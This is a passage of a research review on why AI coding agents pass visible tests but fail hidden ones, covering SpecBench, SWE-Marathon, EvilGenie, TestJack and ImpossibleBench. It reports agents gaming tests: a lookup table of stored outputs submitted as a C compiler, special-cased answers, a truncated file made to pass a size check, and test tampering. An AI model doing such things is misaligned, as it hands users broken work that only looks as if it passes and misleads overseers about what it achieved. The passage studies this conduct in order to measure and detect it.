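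The models may also have seen the original programs' source code in training, since most of the programs are open source. Code reproduced from memory would pass both visible and hidden tests, which would narrow the gap. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed to rebuild some that did. It concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, although it can't rule out some contribution.

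A reader's comment on The Epoch Brief also objects that most of the programs are collections of standard functions with little overall structure. The commenter offers no measurements, but gotree partly fits the description. It has 16,000 lines, an average of at most 400 per command, and many of its commands could work separately. A SQL database has fewer features that an agent can build in isolation, so two programs with equally long references can differ greatly in how much their parts depend on one another.

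### Has anyone repeated the result?

The 27-point figure comes from one benchmark, SpecBench, and from models that developers have since replaced. No one appears to have published a replication of SpecBench's size trend, and no other benchmark seems to report visible and hidden scores by program size. There also seem to be no SpecBench results for models released since June 2026.

Cole and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on tasks that allow 4 to 18 hours of work. Ten of the eleven models they plot have gaps between 10 and 22 points, and Gemini 4 Argon has a gap of 35, so newer models evidently still do better on the cases they can see. But many of these tasks involve improving existing software or designing something other than a program, and Cole and colleagues don't sort them by code size. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code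 Generation* also reports how often programs that passed the visible tests failed hidden ones, but it compares methods rather than program sizes.

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) compares programs by size. Claude Code agents repeatedly inspected and repaired command-line utilities that AI agents had written. The inspecting agents stopped finding faults of high or medium severity in the smallest utilities after one or two rounds, but larger programs needed substantially more. This suggests that larger agent-written programs contain a greater number of serious faults, as they would even if the number of faults per line stayed constant. The number of rounds also partly reflects how thorough the inspecting agents were, because they sometimes missed repeated instances of the same fault. The comparison doesn't show how many of the faults a visible test suite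 would have missed.

Results for newer models on SpecBench would help show how better models affect the trend. They might reduce the gap by a similar amount at every size, which would leave the slope at about 27 points per tenfold increase in size, or they might reduce it mostly on long tasks, which would lower the slope. Zhao and colleagues found smaller average gaps for stronger models, but they don't give separate slopes for strong and weak ones.

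Researchers could isolate the effect of size by having agents build the same kind of program at several sizes, such as a database with five, ten and then twenty features. Every version would use the same language and the same number of visible tests per feature, and agents would get proportionally more time for the larger versions. If the gap still grew, neither sparser tests nor a change of language could explain it.

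## Why would larger programs have a larger gap?

SpecBench's longer tasks also have fewer visible tests per line of code, so the size trend alone doesn't show why the gap grows. Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to features that have to work together. They argue that as a program grows, the connections between its parts multiply much faster than the tests of single features. There are at least three other possible explanations: agents may have too few tests for the amount of code, they may patch each failure without keeping a shared design, or the combinations in large programs may be too hard for current models. More than one of these explanations could be true.

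### Features combine in more ways

A program with n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features that could interfere with each other. A program with 10 features has 45 such pairs, and one with 40 features has 780, about 17 times as many. SpecBench's visible tests check one feature at a time, so they leave these pairs unchecked.

Faults that appear only when several conditions coincide are common in human-written software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure in 329 error reports from a large data system that NASA was developing, and compared the counts with those from earlier studies of other software. For example, if a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two. The figures below come from *Practical Combinatorial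 Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards agency NIST.

| Software | Failures needing at least two conditions | At least three | Most conditions any failure needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA data system | 32% | 7% | 4 |
| Medical devices | 34% | 3% | 4 |
| Web server | 58% | 30% | 6 |
| Web browser | 71% | 24% | 6 |
| Network security software | 83% | 38% | 5 |

The counts are rough because only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls had enough detail to include, and some browser and server failures may have needed fewer conditions than the researchers assumed. The pattern was still consistent enough that NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls it the "interaction rule". Under this rule, one or two conditions trigger most failures, and six are enough to trigger nearly all.

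These conditions are input values, and two of them can belong to the same feature, so the table probably overstates how many faults need two features to appear. The shares also don't vary with program size in any obvious way. The web server and the NASA system each had about 100,000 lines, but the server had nearly twice the share of failures that needed a combination of conditions.

Repairing a program against single-feature tests would raise the share of faults that need a combination of conditions. Suppose a first draft has 68 faults that need one condition and 32 that need more, as in the NASA system. The agent repairs nine in ten of the 68, because the visible tests expose them, but only one in ten of the 32. About 7 single-condition faults and 29 combination faults remain, so four-fifths of the remaining faults need a combination. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that testing and use might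 shift the pattern in this direction, although the 2004 study found no clear difference between software in development and software in use.

### Why the number of pairs isn't enough

More pairs in a program don't by themselves make a hidden test more likely to fail, because each test uses only a few features. Suppose every feature works alone and each pair of features works together with probability r, independently of the others. A test that combines k features passes if all of its pairs work:

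P(pass) = r^(k(k − 1)/2)

If r is 95%, a test of three features depends on three pairs and passes 86% of the time, while a test of six features depends on 15 pairs and passes 46% of the time.

The formula doesn't include the total number of features in the program. A 40-feature program would have about 39 faulty pairs and a 10-feature program about two, but a three-feature test would pass 86% of the time on either. If both programs passed all their visible tests, each would have a 14-point gap.

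The gap can widen with size only if the hidden tests of larger programs combine more features or each pair of features becomes less reliable. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many features each hidden test combines. If every test combined three, the reliability of each pair would have to fall from 95% to about 84% to add 27 points to the gap.

Limited time could cause a fall like that. Suppose an agent can check 45 pairs in one run, which is every pair in the 10-feature program but only 6% of the pairs in the 40-feature one. If checked pairs work 99% of the time and unchecked pairs 90%, three-feature tests would pass about 97% of the time on the small program and 74% on the large one. The pass rate falls in this example because the larger program has more pairs but the agent can't check any more of them.

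Covering the pairs takes fewer tests than there are pairs, because one test can cover many of them. Kuhn and colleagues describe a device with 20 inputs, with 10 possible values each. It has 10^20 possible settings, but 180 tests are enough to cover every pair of values. If the number of values per input stays the same, the number of tests needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Going from 10 inputs to 40 multiplies the number of tests by about 1.6 and the number of pairs of inputs by about 17.

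This shortcut may not work as well for software that depends on the order of events, such as databases and emulators. Somebody also has to work out the right answer for every test. Still, a large number of pairs doesn't make them untestable.

### Too few tests for the code

A result from learning theory called the Occam bound relates a program's length to the number of tests needed to trust it.

The bound assumes that the tests are independent random samples of the inputs the program will meet in use. A program that gives wrong answers on a fraction ε of those inputs passes n tests with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). There are 2^L possible programs of L bits. The chance that any of them with an error rate above ε passes all n tests is therefore at most 2^L × e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least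 1 − δ, every L-bit program that passes all n tests satisfies:

error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

With δ = 0.05 and 59 tests, the average for a SpecBench task, the right-hand side reaches 1 when the program is about 80 bits long, the length of ten characters of text. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for any longer program. Even if each line of code carried only 10 bits, guaranteeing an error rate below 10% would take about 350,000 tests for SpecBench's average short task and 3.2 million for its average long one.

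The bound can't explain why the gap grows between 5,000 and 50,000 lines, because it gives no guarantee at either size. Its main assumption also fails here, because single-feature tests aren't random samples of real use. Even with millions of them, the bound would apply only to further single-feature tests, not to the hidden suite's tests, which combine features. The bound also takes no account of the specification.

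Even without the bound, the gap would grow if visible tests covered a smaller share of a larger program's features. Suppose a small program has 50 features with one visible test each, while a large program has 500 features and only 50 visible tests. Tested features always work, and untested ones work 90% of the time. Hidden tests that use three features would always pass on the small program but only about 75% of the time on the large one, even if features never interfered with each other.

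It is unclear whether SpecBench's large tasks have untested features of this kind. Zhao and colleagues write that the visible suite contains tests for each individual feature. If so, and if each visible test checks only one feature, a task can't have more features than visible tests. A long task with the average 54 tests would have at most 1,431 pairs of features, hardly more than the 1,378 of a short task with 53. The SQL database, with 15 visible tests, would have far fewer possible pairs than the JSON parser, with 45.

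This poses a problem for Zhao and colleagues' preferred explanation. If the visible tests cover every feature, the large programs have about as many features as the small ones, so growth in the number of pairs of features can't explain the trend. The visible tests must skip some features if the large programs have many more of them, and part of the gap may then come from features that nobody tested. The number of features depends heavily on how they are defined, since SELECT could count as one feature or several dozen.

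Agents can write extra tests themselves, but those tests also miss faults. Sion and April planted 46 faults in the small services from their study. Tests written by the agent that built the services caught fewer of them than tests written by a second agent that had not seen the first agent's work. The faults that the first agent's tests missed included subtle interactions.

### Local repairs without a shared design

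The features of a large program need to share some parts. In a SQL database, for example, every part should consult the same record of which columns exist. An agent that responds to one failing test at a time can fix each failure where it appears and never build that record. Zhao and colleagues suggest that longer runs can add such fixes for individual features without improving the parts they share. The problem could get worse with size, because a larger program needs more repairs and an agent can fit a smaller fraction of it in context.

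Agents tend to add new code to functions that are already complicated. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages and new requirements at every stage. In one problem, a tool that searches Python files later has to handle five other languages, so an agent that has written Python-specific logic throughout has to rewrite a lot of code. Each stage begins without the earlier conversation, so the agent has to work out the existing design from the code.

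Orlanski and colleagues measured "structural erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They define the mass of a function as:

mass = paths × √lines

Here "paths" is the number of independent routes through the function, which rises with each branch. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with more than 10 paths. For example, a function with 16 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 160. If the rest of the program is ten functions with 4 paths and 16 lines each, they together also have a mass of 160, and erosion is 50%. If the agent then extends the big function to 24 paths and 144 lines, its mass rises to 288 and erosion to 64%.

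Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. On average, the agents' code was twice as eroded as that of 473 open-source Python projects. Instructions to write cleaner code reduced erosion at the start but didn't slow its growth.

The programs also got less correct. The pass rate on core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows, fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last. Erosion isn't necessarily the reason, since the later stages may also be harder. Differences in erosion between models also don't closely match differences in correctness. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote much more eroded code than GPT-5.5 (0.75 against 0.49), yet the two passed the core tests in almost the same share of stages, 67.3% and 66.8%. GPT-5.5 passed every test in more stages, 14.8% against 9.7%.

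Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested more directly whether agents' code is a poor foundation for more code. They took 280 sequences of 20 consecutive changes from the histories of 140 Python projects and had agents make the changes in order. Hidden tests checked the code after every change, but the agents never learned the results. In separate runs, Cuadron and Gupta compared how often an agent succeeded at the next change when the earlier changes had been made by the developers, by the agent correctly, or by the agent with an undetected mistake.

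Agents succeeded nearly as often when building on their own correct code as on the developers' code. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded at 96.5% of next changes on the developers' code and 95.9% on its own correct code, and no model showed a difference of more than 4 points. Undetected mistakes lowered success much more. A change failed about twice as often on code that contained one, and 9 to 19 points more often than the same change on the developers' code. That comparison counts only the new change's own tests, so tests that fail because of the old mistake don't inflate it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded 95.8% of the time when no earlier change had failed and 61.1% when three or more had.

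These results are evidence against the idea that agents' code is a bad foundation just because of how agents structure it. They are weaker evidence about SpecBench, where agents design the whole program, because the 20 changes start from a project that people designed. Orlanski and colleagues object to benchmarks of this kind because the agent never faces the consequences of its own early design decisions. The correct agent code was also a selected sample, since the agents retried each change until it passed.

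Undetected mistakes alone could make the gap grow with program size. A larger program takes more steps to build, and each step may add a fault that the visible tests miss and later code then relies on. Even if no step gets harder, the chance of at least one failure rises with the number of steps. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents completed 95% of changes taken one at a time. At that rate, an agent would complete 20 independent changes in a row about 36% of the time. The agents completed 39% of the sequences without missing a change or breaking an earlier test.

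### Combinations that are too hard

An agent may also fail a hidden test because the model can't build the combination of features that the test checks, whatever tests it gets. Zhao and colleagues attribute the size trend more to the growing connections between features than to the difficulty of any single feature, but they also conclude from their experiment with added tests that some combinations are genuinely hard. These claims are compatible if models can build the single features but not all of the combinations.

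The gap can grow with program size only if the hidden pass rate falls more than the visible one. If large programs were harder in every respect, both pass rates would fall together, and the gap might not change. In SpecBench, visible scores stayed close to the maximum for both strong and weak models, while hidden scores varied widely.

Stronger models left smaller gaps, as expected if ability limits the models. However, Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. A model that does well on it may also be better at designing programs or writing its own tests, so the ranking can't show that difficulty causes the gap.

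Cuadron and Gupta provide better evidence that some work is simply harder. On the first attempt, all ten models failed the same 16% of the sequences, and all ten completed another 16%. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one of the 280 sequences would be expected to have either result. The stronger models also completed more of the changes rather than a different selection of them. But every sequence has 20 changes, so these figures don't show that difficulty rises with program size.

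Calling a combination hard doesn't explain why agents fail at it if their failure is the only evidence that it's hard. A fair test needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the agents' results, such as the time an experienced programmer takes to get the same combination working.

### Experiments that would tell them apart

Existing results rule out little beyond the Occam bound and a simple count of pairs. Four experiments could separate the rest.

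| Experiment | Informative result | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Compare hidden tests that combine the same number of features on small and large programs | Pass rates are equal at both sizes | The hidden tests of large programs combine more features |
| Add single-feature tests until every program has the same number per feature | The gap stops growing with size | Large programs have too few tests |
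| Give agents a skeleton program, written by people, that contains the shared data structures | The gap shrinks mainly on large programs | Agents lose or never build a shared design |
| Have agents build only the features in a failed combination, as a small program | The combination still fails | The combination is too hard for the model |

If Zhao and colleagues kept the result of each hidden test, someone could make the comparison in the first row without new runs by labeling each test with the number of features it uses.

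The small-program experiment would also require few resources. If an agent's SQL database can't group by a joined column, the agent could build a tiny database with only JOIN and GROUP BY and run the same query. If the query worked, that would mean the model can handle the combination and failed in the full database because of something else, such as the design, the number of tests or the time available.

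## What do programs that pass only the visible tests look like?

Zhao and colleagues read some of the programs that SpecBench's agents wrote and sorted them into four categories: genuine solutions, deliberate exploits, feature isolation and edge-case gaps. The flawed programs range from a C compiler that can't compile anything to largely sound programs that fail only on unusual inputs. Special-casing, where code handles the tested values and little else, falls between memorised answers and honest mistakes.

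### Memorised answers

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. To test one, SpecBench gives it a short C program, runs the compiled program and compares its output with the expected output. On this task, Codex compiled the visible test programs with GCC, an established C compiler already on the machine, and recorded what each program printed. It then wrote a 2,900-line table of those outputs and submitted it as a compiler.

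The table identifies each test program by its hash, a short code computed from the program's text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character almost certainly gives a different one. When the supposed compiler receives a file, it computes the hash, looks it up in the table and produces instructions that print the stored answer, without analysing the C code.

Suppose one of the visible tests is a program that prints the result of `2+3`. The table below shows what happens to that program and to two versions that differ by one character.

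| | Original: `2+3` | Digit changed: `2+4` | Space added: `2 +3` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash found in the table? | Yes | No | No |
| Stored answer | 5 | None | None |
| Correct output | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The added space makes no difference in C, but it changes the hash, so the lookup fails even though the stored answer would still be right.

The table scored 97% on the visible tests, probably 45 of the 46, and 0% on the hidden ones. The zero suggests that it accepted programs it didn't contain, or failed on them in a way that the tests didn't count as a rejection. If it had stopped with an error on each of those programs, it would have passed the 61 hidden tests that require a compiler to reject invalid code and scored about 20%.

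There were probably other tables like this one. Its gap was 97 points, and Zhao and colleagues mention lookup tables with gaps of up to 99 points on the same task.

The table passes the visible tests because they check only the printed output, and only for programs the agent has already seen. More visible tests wouldn't help, since the agent could add their answers to the table too. Any new C program exposes the trick, as does a quick look at the code, which has no parser (the part of a compiler that works out a program's structure).

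A program can also read the answers from the test file while it runs. In EvilGenie, a benchmark of short programming problems that make cheating easy, Gabor and colleagues put the visible test cases in a file next to the agent's solution. They held back 30% of the cases for each problem, up to ten, and wrote them to a different file after the agent had finished. A solution that looked up its answers in the original file wouldn't find the held-back cases there.

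### Special cases

A program with special cases does some real work, but it treats the tested values differently from the rest. Claude Code wrote one for an EvilGenie problem that required counting the arrangements that satisfy certain conditions. The program tried every arrangement for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger. Claude Code explained in a comment that most large test cases "likely have answer 0". The program passes a large test only if the answer happens to be 0.

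For 145 problems with fair tests, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, wrote about 30 solutions of this general kind, which Gabor and colleagues call heuristic. Only six passed the visible tests, and three of those also passed the hidden tests. The hidden cases were a random sample from the same collection as the visible ones, so if the collection had few cases that would break a shortcut, the hidden sample probably had few as well.

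A more recent study, *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), looked for faults in patches that had passed the official tests of five benchmarks, including DeepSWE, which has long programming tasks and tests written specifically for it. Agents can't always run a benchmark's official tests, so the faulty patches aren't all cases of overfitting to visible tests, but they show what kind of faulty code can pass a test suite.

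One DeepSWE task involved saving compressed snapshots of running programs. The official tests checked that one compressed snapshot was smaller than another, but not that either could be decompressed. If the agent's snapshot came out too large, its code cut the data off one byte short of the size it had to beat. If the other snapshot was 500 bytes and the agent's was 620, the code kept the first 499 bytes and threw away the rest. The result passed the size check but was no longer a valid compressed file. A comment beside the code reads "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible". A test that decompressed the snapshot and compared it with the original would catch this.

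Yao and colleagues found such faults by having a coding agent write new tests from each task's description. They kept only the tests that the reference solution passed, ran them on the agents' patches, and had a second agent check that any failed test covered something the description required. Of 4,487 patches that had passed the official tests, 34.4% failed at least one new test. That figure includes faults of every kind, even unintentional mistakes. It also depends on a language model's judgment of which tests were fair, so some of the rejected patches may be correct.

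Special cases may be common during training too. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) ran an automated review of a Qwen-Turbo model's attempts at software tasks and flagged 30% of them for "visible-test overfitting", though the flags mark suspicious behaviour rather than confirmed exploits. The flagged attempts succeeded 52% of the time, compared with about 64% for the rest. Writing code around the visible tests may have hurt the model's chances, or the model may have done it mainly on tasks it was already struggling with.

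A special case isn't always a fault. One EvilGenie problem has many valid answers, but for the input 1 its test accepts only the pair (20250126, 1). A program that stored this pair for that input would still answer correctly. A correct program without the special case would almost certainly fail the test.

### Feature isolation

Code with feature isolation can look reasonable because each feature works on its own. In SpecBench's SQL database task, agents often wrote separate handlers for SELECT, JOIN, GROUP BY and HAVING. One such program passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

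Take a database with two small tables. The employees table has the columns name and dept_id, and the departments table has id and name.

| employees.name | employees.dept_id |
|---|---|
| Ana | 1 |
| Ben | 1 |
| Chen | 2 |

| departments.id | departments.name |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sales |
| 2 | Legal |

This query asks which departments have more than one employee:

```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
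FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 1;
```

The query returns Sales, with two employees. A correctly built database computes this by passing an intermediate table from step to step, along with a list of its columns and where each came from. JOIN produces three rows: Ana in Sales, Ben in Sales and Chen in Legal. GROUP BY finds departments.name in the column list and makes two groups, Sales with a count of 2 and Legal with a count of 1. HAVING then uses the counts to keep only Sales.

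Now suppose the handlers are separate. The JOIN handler matches the rows correctly but then discards its list of columns. The GROUP BY handler was written for queries on a single table, so it takes its column names from the table after FROM, which is employees. It finds only name and dept_id there and misses the department name that the join added to each row.

The result depends on how the GROUP BY handler treats a name it can't find. If it looks for the full name departments.name, it stops with an error. Zhao and colleagues describe a failure of this kind, in which GROUP BY could not resolve a column from a join. If the handler ignores the table's name and looks only for "name", it finds the employees' names instead. It then makes three groups of one person each, HAVING removes all three, and the query returns an empty result. This is worse than an error because an empty result could easily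 be the correct answer to a different query.

HAVING can fail separately because it needs the count for each group. If the GROUP BY handler prints its counts without storing them, HAVING has nothing to compare with 1. Zhao and colleagues found that the faulty databases had no shared record of columns, their temporary names in queries, or totals such as counts.

These programs pass the visible tests because each handler can pass its own tests without sharing anything with the others. A JOIN test needs only matching rows, and a GROUP BY test can use a single table. Even thousands of new single-table queries would not reveal the missing column list, but one query that groups by a joined column would.

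It's also harder to repair than most bugs. Changing the GROUP BY handler to search the second table as well would fix this query, but a query that sorts by a joined column might still fail. A proper repair means rewriting most of the handlers.

### Edge-case gaps

A program with an edge-case gap has a sound overall design but mishandles some unusual inputs. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, say that code written by language models often works on typical inputs but fails on invalid ones and other corner cases that the specification covers. The large compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision has such a gap. It handles most valid C programs correctly but also accepts many invalid ones.

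Yao and colleagues found a smaller example in another DeepSWE task, which asked agents to extend ABS, a scripting language. The new feature let a user assign values to selected positions in a list, including in reverse order. The instruction `a[::-1] = a` should therefore reverse the list `a`. One agent's code copied the values across one at a time, writing directly into the original list. Starting from [1, 2, 3], it would do the following:

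1. Copy the first value, 1, into the last position. The list becomes [1, 2, 1].
2. Copy the second value, 2, into the middle position, which changes nothing.
3. Copy the third value into the first position. This value was 3, but step 1 replaced it with 1, so the list stays [1, 2, 1].

The correct result is [3, 2, 1]. The official tests always assigned values from a separate list, such as [50, 30, 10], which the code handles correctly because nothing overwrites the values before it reads them. A test that assigned a list to itself would expose the bug. The agent could fix it by copying the values to a temporary list first, without changing the rest of the program.

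Honest mistakes like this also produced small gaps in EvilGenie. On the problems with fair tests, its three commercial agents wrote a total of four legitimate solutions that passed every visible test but failed one hidden test each. Each solution either missed an edge case or was too slow for the largest input.

Some edge-case failures result from an unclear specification. In a third DeepSWE task, users could choose where to save a program's output by writing a format, a colon and a file name. Many agents' patches couldn't handle file names that contained a colon. The reference solution could, but the task description didn't make clear that this was required. Yao and colleagues treat this as a defect in the description and don't count it against the patches.

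### How common is each kind?

In SpecBench, deliberate exploits are rare and failures to combine features are much more common. Zhao and colleagues chart the share of programs in each of their four categories by agent and by model strength. For every agent, a substantial share of programs had feature isolation or edge-case gaps. Weaker models produced fewer genuine solutions and more programs with feature isolation than stronger models did. The commentary on the charts gives no numbers for these differences.

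The labels are less reliable than the pass rates because Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they chose the "representative" programs they manually inspected, how many they read, or how they decided borderline cases. If they chose programs partly because the type of failure was clear, the shares wouldn't represent all 2,046 runs. They also divided the models into stronger and weaker groups by SWE-bench score, but ranked them by score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, when comparing gaps. The two rankings may not agree for every model.

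A program can also have several faults at once. For example, a database with separate handlers might also mishandle empty values, and labeling it with only one fault would hide the other. The hidden tests also affect which faults a reader notices. SpecBench's hidden tests mostly combine features, so they are good at finding feature isolation. A hidden suite that tested unusual values in one feature at a time would find more edge-case gaps but could miss feature isolation entirely.

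Running several kinds of new tests would make the labels easier to check. The table below gives the expected results for each kind of program.

| Kind of program | Ordinary new inputs, one feature | Unusual inputs, one feature | Several features combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Special cases | Often fails | Often fails | Often fails |
| Feature isolation | Passes | Usually passes | Often fails |
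| Edge-case gaps | Passes | Sometimes fails | Usually passes |

SpecBench's hidden scores mostly reflect the last column, where special cases and feature isolation look alike.

Bug fixes show a different mix of errors. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which strengthens the tests in SWE-bench, reports that about one in five patches counted as correct are wrong. It attributes 46% of the errors to faulty logic and 29% to incomplete fixes, where a patch repairs the main case but misses related places in the code. Another 13% come from confusing data types, such as text and numbers, and 12% involve boundary cases such as empty inputs.

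None of those categories corresponds to feature isolation, although incomplete fixes resemble it because one part of the code no longer matches the others. Agents have less opportunity to isolate features when they fix bugs, because the project's developers have already built the parts that the features share. Some of the rejected patches may also be valid. Yao and colleagues point out that SWE-ABS derives its expected results from the original fix, so its tests can be overspecified.

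## Are agents cheating, or failing to build the program?

A compiler that prints stored answers and a database whose GROUP BY can't find a joined column both pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. The compiler's agent gamed the tests, but the database's agent may have tried to build the whole program and fallen short. Pass rates alone can't distinguish the two cases, so researchers also have to look at what agents did during their runs and how they behave when the tests can't be passed without cheating.

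### Why SpecBench calls every gap reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues start from the specification, which requires every combination of features that the hidden tests check. So if a program passes the visible suite but fails the hidden one, the agent has raised its visible score beyond the point where that score tracked the developer's goal. In reinforcement learning terms, the visible pass rate is a proxy reward, the hidden pass rate stands for the true objective, and reward hacking is the divergence between them, whatever the agent was trying to do.

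An honest but weak programmer could leave the same gap between visible and hidden test scores as one who cheats. Suppose a student writes each feature of a database but runs out of time before making them work together. The program passes all the visible tests and 40% of the hidden ones. A classmate gets the same two scores by storing the visible tests' answers and adding just enough real code to pass 40% of the hidden tests. Both programs have a gap of 60 percentage points, even though only the classmate cheated.

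Zhao and colleagues partly concede this when they write that the agent behind the faulty database was not deliberately hacking. Their measure, the gap between visible and hidden scores, is also broader than the theory they cite, which they summarise as optimising a proxy while degrading the true objective. The stored-answers compiler fits that summary, because the visible score rose and the hidden score fell to zero when it replaced the same run's genuine compiler. But if the student's database had gone from 50% visible and 20% hidden to 100% and 40%, the gap would have doubled even though the program had improved on both suites.

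The large C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision is an even harder case for the definition. Nobody developed it against SpecBench's visible tests, so it can't have been written to game them, yet it still has a gap, mostly because it accepts invalid programs. Zhao and colleagues still call this reward hacking, because the compiler's developers had relied on another test suite that never checked invalid programs. They blame the structure of that suite rather than the model's ability or the human supervision. Their explanation is convincing, but it describes incomplete testing rather than cheating.

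Whether an agent cheats or fails to build the program, the user gets a broken program. The distinction matters more for predicting how better models will behave, because they should be better at building the program but could also be better at finding exploits.

### Do abler models leave smaller gaps?

In SpecBench, models score nearly the same on the visible tests, so the difference between them comes almost entirely from the hidden tests. Weaker models could evidently build individual features well enough to pass the visible tests, but had more trouble making the features work together.

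This fits the explanation that agents are unable to build the program. Gaming would explain the trend only if weaker models cheated more, but deliberate exploits were rare, and weaker models' programs instead had more feature isolation. But the trend alone doesn't rule out gaming, because a model that can't do the work has more reason to look for a shortcut.

Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, which is a rough measure for this purpose because it doesn't involve writing code. The paper names only eight models. Two of them, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, ran in their developers' own harnesses, while the other six ran in OpenCode, so some of the difference between models could come from the harness. The smaller gaps can also still be large, since Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had gaps of more than 40 points.

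An earlier study, included as an appendix to Zhao and colleagues' paper, suggests that the kind of task matters too. The researchers gave three strong models 43 tasks in speeding up small programs for graphics processors, along with ten optimisation problems, and counted how often a model improved the visible score without improving the hidden one.

| Model | Graphics processor tasks | Optimisation problems |
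|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |

The order of the models reverses between the columns, although the figures for the ten optimisation problems are noisy. Like SpecBench's gap, these percentages measure outcomes. On the graphics tasks, the hidden score was how fast a whole AI model trained with the new code, so an honest improvement to one small part might not have raised it.

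### What agents did on SWE-Marathon

Evidence of gaming has to come from the record of a run. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu et al., 2026) collected 1,300 such records from 20 long tasks, including building a C compiler and a working copy of Slack. Each task would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, and the agents had 2 to 10. Most tasks come with visible tests, but stricter hidden checks decide the result. Thirteen combinations of agent and model attempted each task five times, and none passed more than 30% of its attempts.

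A language model then reviewed each run's actions, submitted code and test results, and gave the run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 meant that the agent had taken at least one exploit-shaped action, such as probing the grading system or opening a solution file, and 179 runs (13.8%) met this threshold. Of these, 132 (10.2% of all runs) scored at least 0.85, which meant that the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass. The bypasses, none of which earned credit, included tampering with tests, delegating the work to a prohibited program, and hard-coding expected answers.

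| Model | Runs | Runs with an exploit-shaped action | Runs that shipped a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 28.5% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 27.5% | 22.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 100 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9.0% | 1.0% |
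| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 96 of the 132 bypasses but less than a third of the runs. Ability is unlikely to explain this, since Claude Opus 4.7 did only moderately better than GPT-5.5 on MirrorCode, yet in these runs it submitted one bypass compared with GPT-5.5's 52. Claude Opus 4.8 took actions that looked like exploits in nine runs but left a bypass in the submitted work only once.

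Ordinary failure was still more common than gaming. Desai and colleagues sorted 526 failed runs from ten of the tasks by cause. In 41.6% the agent submitted code that didn't work, in 31.4% it ran out of time, and in 15.4% it tried to game the grading. In the rest, it stopped too early or checked its work badly. A run with any sign of cheating was counted as gaming, whatever else went wrong, so some of the 15.4% might have failed anyway. GPT-5.5 assigned the labels, including those for its own runs, and Desai and colleagues didn't check whether another model would agree.

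The harness also seems to affect how often a model cheats. Gaming accounted for 24 of GPT-5.5's 42 analysed failures (57%) with Terminus 2, an open-source harness, but only 24% of its failures with Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code had no gaming failures, but had the highest share of failures from poor checking of its own work.

Several of the exploits began as honest attempts. One GPT-5.5 agent worked on the C compiler for about 500 steps, then gave up on some of the required language features and wrote code to produce the outputs that visible tests expected. Another agent decided after about 25 steps that its task was infeasible and began planning a way around the tests. These agents cheated because they couldn't build the program, or thought they couldn't. Gaming the tests also used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task.

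Desai and colleagues' audit detects only exploits that leave a trace in the record or set off one of the grading system's checks. They acknowledge that it can't measure silent overfitting to visible tests. An agent that wrote separate handlers for SELECT and JOIN, without doing anything suspicious, would look like any other agent whose program failed. The 10.2% is therefore a lower bound on exploits and can't be compared with SpecBench's gaps, which come mostly from silent overfitting.

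### Tests that no honest program can pass

One way to distinguish cheating from lack of skill is to give agents tests that no correct program can pass. ImpossibleBench, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), changes the tests of existing coding problems so that they contradict the specification or each other. For the sorting function, such a test might require the output [2, 1] for the input [2, 1]. A correct sort fails this test, so an agent that passes every test must have special-cased the wrong answer or interfered with the test.

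Gabor and colleagues report that, with a full harness, GPT-5 gamed the altered contest problems about 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5%. On their own benchmark, EvilGenie, the rates were much higher for nine problems whose tests contain errors or accept only one of several valid answers. Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers on four of them, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4 on three. On the 145 problems with fair tests, the rate was 0.7% for Codex and 2.1% for Claude Code.

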